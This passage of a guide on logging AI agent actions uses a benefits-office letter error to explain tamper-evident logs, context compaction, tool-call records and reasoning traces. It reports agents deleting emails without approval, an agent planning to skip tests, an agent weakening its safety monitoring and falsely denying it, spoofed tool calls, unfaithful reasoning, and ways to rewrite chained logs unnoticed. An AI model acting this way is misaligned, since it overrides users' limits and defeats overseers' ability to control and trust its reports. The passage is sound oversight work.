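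Similar field names can have different meanings. Kühlewind and Birkholz use "parent_id" for the event that prompted an action, whereas Sharif's "parent_record_id" refers to the previous record in the session, which may be unrelated to the action. Sharif's format has separate fields to match a tool's reply to its call and an action to its authorisation. When a sub-agent works in parallel, it gets its own session identifier, and the record of the delegation must refer to it.

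Lamport also described a counter that can replace physical time for sorting. Each process increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. The receiver then moves its own counter past the value it received. The research sub-agent would number its two events 1 and 2, and the letter sub-agent would number its events 3 and 4. Sorting by number gives a correct order here. But a lower number does not prove that an event happened before another, because concurrent events also get numbers. The parent-step references are still necessary to show which events depend on earlier ones.

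References can also establish the order of approvals. In Zhao's case, the agent's log entry for the properly approved email includes the approval's identifier, g-5531. The agent could not have logged that identifier before the authorisation server created it, so the approval must have come before the entry, even if one clock was several seconds off, unless someone added the identifier to the log later.

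### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length digest. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and writes each digest as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the input produces a different digest, and nobody has a practical way to find another input with the same digest.

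The chain works as follows:

1. The software writes the first record with its "prev_hash" field (the digest of the previous record) left empty.
2. Before writing the next record, it puts the whole of the previous one into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of fields. Any two programs will then produce the same digest from the same record.
3. It computes the digest and stores it in the new record's "prev_hash" field.
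4. It repeats this for every record until the session ends.

In the draft's notation, where JCS is the standard form and "hex" means writing the result as characters:

`prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))`

To check the log, a verifier recomputes each record's digest and compares it with the copy stored in the next record. Suppose the office keeps one record for each of the seven steps, and someone later changes the manual passage in record 2 to make the model look responsible for the error. The digest of record 2 no longer matches the copy in record 3. If the editor updates that copy, the digest of record 3 changes and no longer matches the copy in record 4. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every later record, up to record 7.

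That is easy for anyone who can write to the whole log, because the hash function is public. The end of the log is even less protected. No later record holds a digest of record 7, so changing it causes no mismatch. If someone deletes records 6 and 7, the remaining five still match one another, and the log looks as if the agent crashed before it sent a letter.

A secret key makes a log harder to rewrite. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a chain whose digests require such a key. In 500 trials on ten-entry logs, the check detected every edit, deletion from the middle, reordering and forged digest. The simulated attacker didn't have the key, however, so the test doesn't show whether the check would detect changes by the benefits office if the office holds the key. None of the trials removed entries from the end of the log.

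Sharif's format also has optional digital signatures, which raise the same question of who holds the key. It stores digests of prompts, outputs and tool parameters instead of the text. An investigator can use these digests to confirm that a saved copy of the letter is unchanged, but can't recover the wording from them. The office would therefore have to keep the text in a separate system.

### Missing events and false entries

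A hash chain protects records only after the software has written them, so it can't reveal an event the software never recorded or an entry that was false from the start. In another part of Zhao's case, the agent's log is signed and chained and passes every check, but it lists three external emails with attachments while the mail gateway shows four. The missing email might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account.

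In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A separate ledger, which recorded traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness, revealed the false records in all 28.

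Logs can also omit events when nobody has interfered with them. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left model replies out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when a model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, and nothing in the saved record indicated a gap.

Sequence numbers can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes that independent recorders number the events on each channel, such as model calls or tool calls, so that a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only for events that pass through a recorder, and only if whoever removes a record can't renumber the rest.

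A second record kept by someone else is a more reliable check. Dai and colleagues compared the harness's records with their outside ledger on 84 new runs, using rules fixed in advance. They found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records. Few deployers could do the same today, since none of the 16 agent frameworks the team reviewed keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. The benefits office could still compare its log with the letter system's records and any copies of the calls that the model provider has kept.

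### Why another party must hold the latest digest

Each digest is computed from the previous record, which itself contains an earlier digest, so the latest digest depends on the entire log up to that point. If the office rewrites an earlier record and recomputes the chain, the final digest changes, and an independent party with a copy of the original digest can detect the difference. If only the office has the original, it can replace that too. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a chained log for AI-assisted work, acknowledges that its chain alone offers no defence against someone who controls the storage and recomputes everything.

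Sharif's draft provides two ways to involve an outsider. When a session closes, the software combines the session's digests into a single digest, which the office can store in a separate system that only allows additions. Alternatively, an independent service called a timestamping authority can receive the digest of an individual record and return it with a signed time. According to the draft, each request takes roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it recommends sending requests in batches.

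The record was created no later than the time the authority gives, but it may be older, and its contents may be wrong. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that anchoring a digest with an outside party can help prove that data existed and has not changed, but doesn't automatically prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised it or whether it is true. The outside party also has to be independent in practice. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture fails if the operators of all its parts collude.

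The timing of the deposit also matters. If the office had deposited its latest digest at midnight on 16 March, a court could be confident that nobody rewrote the agent's log after the claimant complained in April. But the deposit would not show whether anyone changed the log in the thirteen hours between the letter and midnight.

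## Prompts: the user's message and everything else the model read

A log field called "prompt" might hold only the words a person typed, or it might hold everything the model read. The typed words are the user prompt, such as the caseworker's request for the appeal deadline and a letter to the claimant. Everything the model read is the context, which may run to many thousands of tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, about four characters of English on average.)

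In the benefits office's run, the third model call matters most because it requested the letter, which gave a deadline 14 days too late. The table lists each part of the context at that call, with an invented example of how it could have added the 14 days.

| Part of the context | What it is | How it could have led to 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The message that makes the request | It couldn't have: it contains no date and no rule |
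| System prompt | Standing instructions from the developer or deployer | "Add 14 days to deadlines to allow for postage" |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and parameters of each tool | The case-file tool describes the date of the last update as the "decision date" |
| Conversation history | Earlier messages in the session, including the model's own | The caseworker had just asked about another claimant, who had a two-week extension |
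| Stored memory | Notes saved from earlier sessions | A note from December about extra time over the holidays |
| Retrieved text | Documents fetched for the task | A passage from an old edition of the manual with a longer appeal period |
| Tool results | Replies from the tools the agent called | A decision date that a clerk had entered 14 days late |

Each of these explanations is consistent with the question the user typed, and each needs a different fix. The thin record contains only that question, the one part of the context that could not have caused the error.

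Some of the parts overlap. The manual passage is both retrieved text and a tool result, because the agent fetched it with a search tool. Other harnesses search before the first model call and insert the results into the prompt, so no tool call shows where the text came from.

Stored memory is particularly easy to mislabel. In the election experiment described earlier, Hagar inserted each saved note as a hidden message with the role "user", just before the question. A log that records every "user" message as typed by the user would wrongly attribute these notes to them. The notes could also change the answers substantially. When one stated that the user distrusted mainstream media, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24% without a note. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect on average across the six models.

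OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has no separate field for memory, so memory ends up in the system instructions or the messages. A log therefore also needs to label where each piece of context came from, as part of source attribution.

### How a harness shortens the context

Harnesses commonly resend the whole history with every model call, so the context grows with each tool result. *Slipstream* (2026) describes shortening the context as a routine part of long runs. Agent systems often shorten it long before the context window is full, because models become less accurate as their input gets longer.

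There are several ways to do it:

- Truncation discards older messages. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) contrasts this with compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version, often a summary that a model writes.
- Clearing tool results keeps a record that the agent called a tool but replaces the tool's old reply with a placeholder.
- Dropping reasoning removes the text in which the model worked through earlier steps.

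*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction usually works. When the context reaches a set length, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The new context includes the user's original message only to the extent that the summary repeats it.

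Compaction can remove an instruction that still applies. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to act without approval. The agent tried to delete emails anyway. In a post quoted by Simon Willison, Yue wrote that her large inbox had triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page also relies on Yue's account for this explanation.

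Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation with a similar task in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent, running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, deleted no emails without approval before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30, so most sessions that lost the instruction had no unapproved deletions. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction clearly made deletion more likely, but its absence from a summary doesn't prove why a particular email was deleted.

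Estimates of how often instructions disappear when a conversation is shortened vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and found that the summaries and other shortening methods they tested kept only 17% on average. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. The 17% figure comes mostly from smaller models and artificially assembled conversations, so 81% is probably closer to what a commercial coding agent keeps. In those sessions, summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

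Investigators are likely to care most about the instructions that summaries most often omit. If a caseworker began a long session with "Don't send anything until I've checked it", a summary could easily include the task but leave out the condition. Repeated summaries make this worse because each builds on the one before. In another test by Salle and colleagues, a coding task came with three rules against cheating, and the first summary omitted about one of them on average, while the tenth omitted about two.

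### What to log when the context changes

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that a model can also introduce errors when it has to keep a summary short. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), an agent can't afterwards distinguish its own plans in the summary from facts that a tool returned.

Suppose the benefits agent first wrote "The deadline may be 28 April, but I need to check the manual", and the summary shortened this to "Deadline: 28 April". An investigator might think the agent had confirmed the date if the log held only the summary, or that the model had ignored its own caveat if it held only the original messages. The log needs both versions to show that the summary dropped the caveat.

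Each time the harness shortens the context, the log should therefore record:

- when it happened and which method the harness used;
- which earlier messages or tool results the harness removed;
- the exact text that replaced them, including any placeholder;
- which model wrote the summary, and the instructions it received.

The last item matters because the summary may come from a model other than the agent's main one. When Salle and colleagues had a smaller model write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's did not measurably change. An engineer who knew only the main model could blame it for a problem caused by the summarizing model.

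The team also tested a harness that saves the full history to a file before each summary, so the agent can look things up later. This did not improve results, and one older model did worse. The file would still be useful to an investigator, although a copy that the agent can't reach would be safer evidence.

### Storage arithmetic

Storing the complete context at every model call takes up far more space than it needs to, because each context repeats nearly all of the previous one. Suppose that a run has 40 steps, counting only model calls, and that the context grows by 2,000 tokens at each. The first context has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 80,000. Stored whole, they add up to:

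`2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 40) = 2,000 × 820 = 1,640,000 tokens`

If the log stores only what each step added, the total is 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 tokens. For a run of *n* model calls that each add *g* tokens, storing the full prompt for every call takes *g* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while storing only the additions takes *g* × *n*. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly quadruples the total for full prompts but only doubles the total for additions.

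| Model calls | Every context stored whole | Additions only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,640,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | 20.5 |
| 80 | 6,480,000 tokens | 160,000 tokens | 40.5 |
| 160 | 25,760,000 tokens | 320,000 tokens | 80.5 |

At four bytes per token, the 40-step run takes up about 6.6 megabytes stored whole and 0.3 megabytes stored as additions. Either is trivial for one run, but an office with 5,000 such runs a day would store about 33 gigabytes a day whole or 1.6 gigabytes as additions.

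Some real runs are much longer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem. If that total counts the resent history at every turn, and the context grew steadily, only about 100,000 of those tokens were new.

#### How a summary breaks the sum

Storing only the additions works only while each context equals the previous one plus something new. Suppose after call 30 the harness replaces the 60,000-token context with the system prompt and a summary, which total 3,000 tokens. Call 31 adds 2,000 more, so the model receives 5,000 tokens.

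If the log leaves out the summary, an investigator who combines the logged additions will reconstruct a context of 62,000 tokens for call 31. It will include the manual passage from call 4, which was no longer in the model's context, and omit the summary that the model read. The reconstruction will look complete, with no sign of either error.

Logging the replacement text fixes this. It adds at most 3,000 tokens to the 80,000 already stored, an increase of less than 4%. The log must also mark call 31 as a new starting point, so that nobody keeps adding to the old context.

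#### Storing repeated parts once

Another method uses the digests introduced in the previous section. The logging software splits each context into blocks, such as the system prompt, each tool definition and each message. It computes a digest of every block and stores the block's text once, under that digest. The log record for a model call then contains only the digests, in the order the model received the blocks. To rebuild the context, an investigator looks up each digest and joins the texts.

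In the 40-step example, if each addition is one block, the lists contain 820 digests. At 64 characters each, they take up about 52 kilobytes, in addition to the 320 kilobytes of text. This takes slightly more space than storing additions alone, but each list describes a complete context. After a summary, the list becomes shorter and includes the summary's digest, if the software stores the summary as a block. The method also works across runs, so the office could store one copy of a system prompt that thousands of runs share.

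*The Hidden Footprint* (2026) tested this on the data that seven agent frameworks saved from 70 runs. It reduced the data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and checks confirmed that the software could restore the contents of all 310 files. The largest reduction came from a framework that saved the same messages in both an event log and a snapshot of every turn. Inspect's *Log Files*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, reports that logs became about ten times smaller after Inspect began storing repeated messages once and changed its compression method, with larger savings on longer tasks.

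Comparing digests finds only exact repeats. *TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of the tool results in a set of coding runs shared text with another result from the same run, but much of that overlap may be partial. If an agent reads a file, changes one line and reads it again, the two versions have different digests, and the software stores both in full unless it splits them into smaller blocks. A system prompt that includes the current time has the same problem.

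### Why OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default

Cheaper storage removes only one objection to recording everything. OpenTelemetry's conventions have become more cautious about content over time. An older version, in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let logging software capture prompts and responses as long as users could turn capture off. A later version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, allowed capture only if the application had turned it on. Both gave the same three reasons:

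- Privacy: people may type sensitive or identifying information that they don't want sent to a monitoring system.
- Size: programming languages and monitoring systems have practical limits, and some models accept extremely long inputs.
- Performance: sending large amounts of data to a monitoring system may slow the application down.

OpenTelemetry's more recent conventions for client AI spans also mention storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules. An engineer investigating why the agent is slow may not have the right to read claimants' files.

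These are good reasons for a default in general-purpose software, whose authors can't know what people will type into it, but weaker reasons for an organisation to leave the default unchanged when its agent sends letters with legal consequences. In OpenTelemetry's example, a model calls a weather tool to get the weather in Paris. Without content capture, the record includes the tool's name but not the city. The equivalent record in the benefits office would show that the model requested a letter, but not which date it entered.

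OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how to turn on content capture in the coding assistant VS Code Copilot by changing one setting. Even with capture on, the log may contain less than the model read, because OpenTelemetry allows logging software to filter or shorten messages before storing them. The log should mark any such cut, or an investigator may think the harness removed the missing text from the model's context.

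### Full capture or metadata only

Ezell and colleagues argue that developers and deployers should store complete inputs and outputs by default. An organisation can't tell in advance which parts will matter, and it may not be able to recover a missing part later. By the time the claimant complains, someone may have edited the system prompt, the agent may have overwritten its saved notes, and the office may have corrected the case file.

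*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Logging more text therefore does not always make an investigation easier. The length of these runs is a stronger reason to index the log well than to discard text, because the relevant tokens differ from one failure to the next.

The main reasons to keep only metadata are privacy and security. A full log of the benefits agent would gradually become a second copy of the case files, including health and income details, in a system built for engineers. A thief could steal the log instead of breaking into the case system. Redacting those details before storage reduces this risk but can hide the cause of an error.

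Metadata is enough for many everyday tasks, such as finding slow tools, counting failures and tracking costs. It can also show that the context was shortened. In the example above, the recorded input length would drop from 60,000 tokens at call 30 to 5,000 at call 31. An investigator would know that something had disappeared but couldn't find out what.

### Sampling, triggers and short-lived copies

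If the office kept the full context for a random 5% of runs, it could estimate how often letters contain wrong dates, but there would be a 95% chance that it had no full record of the claimant's run.

With a risk trigger, the harness saves the full context when the agent does something consequential, such as posting a letter, making a payment or deleting a file. This suits the benefits office well, because the manual passage and the decision date are both still in the context when the model requests a letter. In a longer run, a summary might have replaced them by then, so the harness would also need to save what it removed at each summary. Triggers miss risks that nobody recognised in advance, such as a caseworker reading out a wrong answer over the phone.

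With short-lived copies, an organisation keeps everything at first and deletes most of it later. Ezell and colleagues recommend an initial retention period that the organisation can extend for an investigation, and longer periods for riskier uses. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. As the claimant's case shows, 30 days can be too short, so the period should depend on how long people have to discover and dispute a mistake.

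An office also can't assume that its model provider has a copy. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers agreements under which the provider stores no data by default. If a customer with such an agreement keeps a record of what the model read, that record is the only one.

An organisation can combine these methods by keeping content and metadata apart. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends putting the content in a separate store with its own access rules and keeping only a reference to it in the trace. It also recommends running the software that uploads the content even for traces that sampling would discard. The benefits office could then let engineers see every run's timings while restricting the claimant's details to people investigating a complaint. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a standard format for these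 references, so the office would have to define its own and make sure the references still work when it changes suppliers.

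## Responses: what the agent said and what it did

The thin record's response field holds only the last of the model's four outputs, the message to the caseworker: "The deadline is 28 April. I have written to the claimant." The other three were tool calls, including the one that posted the letter. A log field called "response" could refer to any of these five things:

| Possible meaning | What it is | In the benefits office |
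|---|---|---|
| Raw output | Everything the model generated at a step, before other software changed it | Four outputs, with any reasoning that came before them |
| Delivered text | What reached a person after filtering and formatting | The message on the caseworker's screen |
| Requested tool calls | Actions the model asked the harness to carry out | Search the manual, look up the decision date, post the letter |
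| Results and effects | What the tools returned, and what changed outside the agent | A letter in the post that gives 28 April |
| The agent's own account | Its description of what it did | "I have written to the claimant" |

A model's raw output can differ from the text delivered to the user, and the difference can affect who is at fault. Suppose the model had added "Please check this date against the current manual", but the office's software removed that warning when it cut the message to two sentences to fit a chat window. Someone who saw only the delivered text would think the model had given no warning, while someone who saw only the raw output would think the caseworker had ignored it. The component-by-component log that Ezell and colleagues recommend would show which component removed the warning.

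A log can also contain text that looks like an action but isn't one. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 5 can occasionally write a tool call as plain text when its reasoning is switched off. A harness that acts only on structured tool calls would then do nothing, even though the log appears to contain an instruction to post a letter.

A log also needs to show whether a message was the final answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, another documentation page, recommends labelling each message as commentary or final answer, because a harness that loses the label may treat an opening remark such as "I'll write to the claimant now" as the end of the task. According to the same page, a model can also reach its token limit before it produces any visible text. The response is then blank, and only its "incomplete" status shows why.

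### The same message with four different letters

The claimant lost the appeal because of the letter, which the thin record doesn't contain. The caseworker would have seen the same two sentences in any of these cases:

- the letter gave the correct date, and only the message to the caseworker was wrong;
- the letter went to a different claimant;
- the letter system posted it twice;
- the letter system rejected it, and nobody received anything.

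The message at least includes the date 28 April. If the agent had written "Done, I've sent the letter", the record would contain no date, and an office that searched its final messages for wrong deadlines would find none of the affected claimants.

### What a tool-call record needs

| Field | Entry for the letter | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Letter system, "post letter" | Which system to ask for its own records |
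| Arguments | Recipient, address and full text | What the agent tried to tell the claimant |
| Authorisation | The permission and credentials behind the call, and the policy that allowed it | Whether the agent was allowed to send the letter |
| Result | "Accepted", with the letter's reference number | A way to find this letter among thousands |
| Error | None; otherwise the code, the cause and the number of attempts | Whether the agent tried and failed, or never tried |
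| State before | No deadline letter on the case | Whether the agent changed or repeated earlier work |
| State after | One letter posted, giving 28 April | Whether the request had the intended effect |

Ezell and colleagues list most of these among the data that developers should keep. For authorisation, they include whether the agent gained access to the tool with the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account it created itself. Permission is easy to leave out of a log that otherwise looks complete. Shi and DiFranzo note, for example, that a trace can record a tool call without the version of the policy that allowed it.

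The request and the result should be separate records, so a crash between them still leaves evidence of the attempt. In JFrog's format, *Agentic process evidence*, one event records the arguments before the call, a second records the result, and both share an identifier.

Recording the state matters most when a call's result is misleading. Suppose the letter system posts a letter but its reply gets lost on the network. The harness records a timeout and tries again, and this time the reply arrives. The log shows one failure and one success, but the claimant receives two letters. The duplicate appears only in the letter system's state. A manual search changes nothing, so the office could record the state only for calls that change something.

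### Approvals, edits and overrides

If the office required a caseworker to approve each letter, the log would need to record that decision too. *Traccia* (2026) describes a governance platform for AI systems that stores the decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments. An investigator would also want the exact text that the reviewer saw, because the reviewer may have approved the full letter or only a pop-up that read "Send letter to claimant?"

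In *Traccia*'s example, people review stored traces, so their approval may come after the agent has acted. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message "records consent too late". They prefer to place checks before actions that are hard to reverse rather than ask for approval at every step, because people tire of constant requests and click through them. Only six of the 63 documents they reviewed clearly showed where such checks were placed.

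A log entry that names a reviewer doesn't necessarily show that a second person checked the work. *Agentic process evidence* has an optional field for reviewers, identified by login or email address, and its sample entries give the same address for the reviewer and the accountable owner. That may be fine for a small software change, but someone who reads "reviewed" might assume the reviewer was someone else.

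People can also do more than approve or refuse. Driouich and colleagues check whether a system lets people disregard, override or reverse its output, and each action leaves different evidence. If a caseworker disregards the agent's draft and writes a new letter, the log should show that nobody used the draft. If she overrides it, perhaps by changing 28 April to 14 April before posting, the log should keep both versions and the name of the person who made the change. If she reverses it by sending a correction, the log should link the second letter to the first. If the log keeps only the final text, a human mistake can look like the agent's, and a good correction can hide a fault that will affect the next claimant.

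*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes logging these exchanges as a minimum for high-risk systems that people and AI operate together. Its list includes transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12. That is the paper's interpretation of the law, but the proposed records would help establish whether a person or the agent chose the date.

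### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The same paper illustrates its proposal with a dispute over a chatbot. The customer won without better logs, so the case is difficult for anyone who argues for them.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot's answer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about these fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline would not pay.

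The decision mentions only one record of the chatbot's words, a screenshot that Moffatt supplied. The decision quotes part of the reply but none of Moffatt's question. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The airline didn't contest the wording, though, and after Moffatt emailed the screenshot in February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

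The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. It rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for what the chatbot said, holding that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

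None of this required anyone to know why the chatbot gave that answer. A full log might have helped Air Canada fix the fault and find other customers who had received the same advice, but it probably wouldn't have changed the result.

In *Moffatt*, Air Canada relied on contract terms without producing them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. Neither piece of missing evidence was a log. Another tribunal might draw the same inference about a company that withheld its chat logs, but *Moffatt* doesn't establish that.

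The claim would have been much harder to prove if Moffatt had not kept a screenshot, or if the airline had disputed it. The tribunal can also accept evidence that a court would not, and a stricter forum might have asked for proof that the screenshot was genuine. In the benefits office, the claimant can likewise use the letter to show what it said, and needs the log only to find out where the date came from. If an agent closes a claim without sending a letter, the claimant has nothing to show, and the tool-call record may be the only evidence of what happened.

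### Reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is part of the raw output and may help an investigator decide where to look. If the benefits agent had written "The manual gives the longer appeal period, so the deadline is 28 April", the office would know to check the manual first. But a deployer often can't obtain the full trace, and the trace may not reflect what produced the answer.

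#### What providers withhold

Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. On its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning field is empty by default, but a customer can request a summary written by a different model. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which the customer can pass back in later calls but cannot read.

OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning, provides summaries only on request and offers an encrypted copy. It does report the number of reasoning tokens. In one example from its documentation, they made up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, so the customer could read only about 14% of what the model generated. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes the returned text as summaries of the model's raw thoughts.

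Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for keeping raw reasoning traces secret. Competitors could train their own models on the traces, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. That list doesn't include an office that wants to know why one letter was wrong, but the office could get raw traces by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines.

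A log entry labelled "chain of thought" might hold the raw trace, a summary or nothing. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can remove hesitation and self-correction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, a summary might turn "28 April, unless the newer edition applies" into "Calculated the deadline as 28 April". The log should label a summary as a summary and, where possible, name the model that wrote it.

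#### How often the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what led to the output. Researchers often test this by planting a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, C. If a model switched to C, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the study checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

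Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and their reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, and was only 35.5% when the hint was a false statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same runs gave 82.6% overall. Young based the test on a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from posting letters as an agent, so none of these figures is the probability that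 a particular trace is faithful.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Mentions of the hint appeared in 93% of traces from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and in none of its answers. Keyword matching is crude, but a gap that large suggests that logging only final answers loses many of the available clues.

Reasoning traces from the newest models may be less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, based mainly on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has reported a similar difficulty with Gemini 4 Argon, although its reasoning remains legible, but Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in its more powerful models. GPT-6 Astra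 can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves no trace to log.

#### Clues but not proof

The best argument for keeping traces is that they can reveal causes nobody would have thought to check. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. OpenAI has also said that chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

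But a trace can mislead in several ways. Davies and Bearman describe models that reach an answer and then produce a plausible justification for it. A model may also need to generate the text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe the underlying computation. In principle, a model could also encode hidden information in its choice of words, but OpenAI reports no evidence of this in GPT-6 Astra.

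A readable trace can also persuade people, or other models, that a wrong answer is right. Li and colleagues used three OpenAI models as a jury to assess analyses of possible security flaws in code. Although the jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one of them, the model wrote that a certain character would cause a program to overflow its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, but human reviewers found that the mechanism it described could not work.

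A compulsory minimum therefore shouldn't include reasoning traces, because many deployers can't get them from their provider. An office should still keep any traces it receives and use them to decide what to check. If the trace mentions a longer appeal period, the investigator can check the logged search result to see whether the manual passage contained it. If it did, the search result is the evidence, and the trace has only saved some time. If it didn't, the investigator should also check the rest of the context, because the model may have taken the period from a saved note or made it up.

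### Checking the agent's account

The sentence "I have written to the claimant" is also model output, and it can be wrong simply because the agent lacked information. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness doesn't show it all the error messages. Similarly, if the benefits office's harness failed to pass on a rejection from the letter system, the agent could report success because it never saw the rejection.

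Other false reports are harder to excuse. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. *Agentic process evidence* cites an independent review of the Hugging Face intrusion that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If a harness builds its list of actions from the model's text, it could log a spoofed call as a real one.

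Shi and DiFranzo point out that the system that acted may also write the explanation, check the work and state how confident it is. Asking the agent afterwards what it did has the same weakness, because its answer is a new output based on whatever remains in its context.

The independent record has to come from something the agent can't write to, such as the letter system's list of posted letters. Checking the agent's claims against that list would expose a letter it claimed to have sent but didn't, but not an action it never mentioned. To find unmentioned actions, the office has to start with every change that the letter and case systems attribute to the agent's account and look for the tool call behind it. If the agent had also changed the appeal deadline in the case file to 28 April, its two-sentence message would not show this, and the next caseworker to open the file would see the wrong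 date.

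## Source attribution: cited, retrieved and used

The source field in the thin record contains only "Policy manual". This might mean that the agent could search the manual, that it did search it, or that its letter referred to it. None of these would show that the manual was the reason the letter gave 28 April.

### Five relations between a source and a response

| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
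|---|---|---|
| Available | The agent could have reached the source with its tools and permissions | A list of connected data stores and the access rights at the time |
| Retrieved | A tool returned the source, or part of it | The tool's reply |
| Placed in the context | The model received the text at a particular step | The harness's record of the context |
| Cited | The response names the source or links to it | The response |
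| Causally responsible | The response would have been different without the source | An experiment |

A log can directly record which sources were available, retrieved, placed in the context and cited, because software handles each of these steps. It can't record whether a source caused the model to write what it did, because that depends on what the model would have written without the source.

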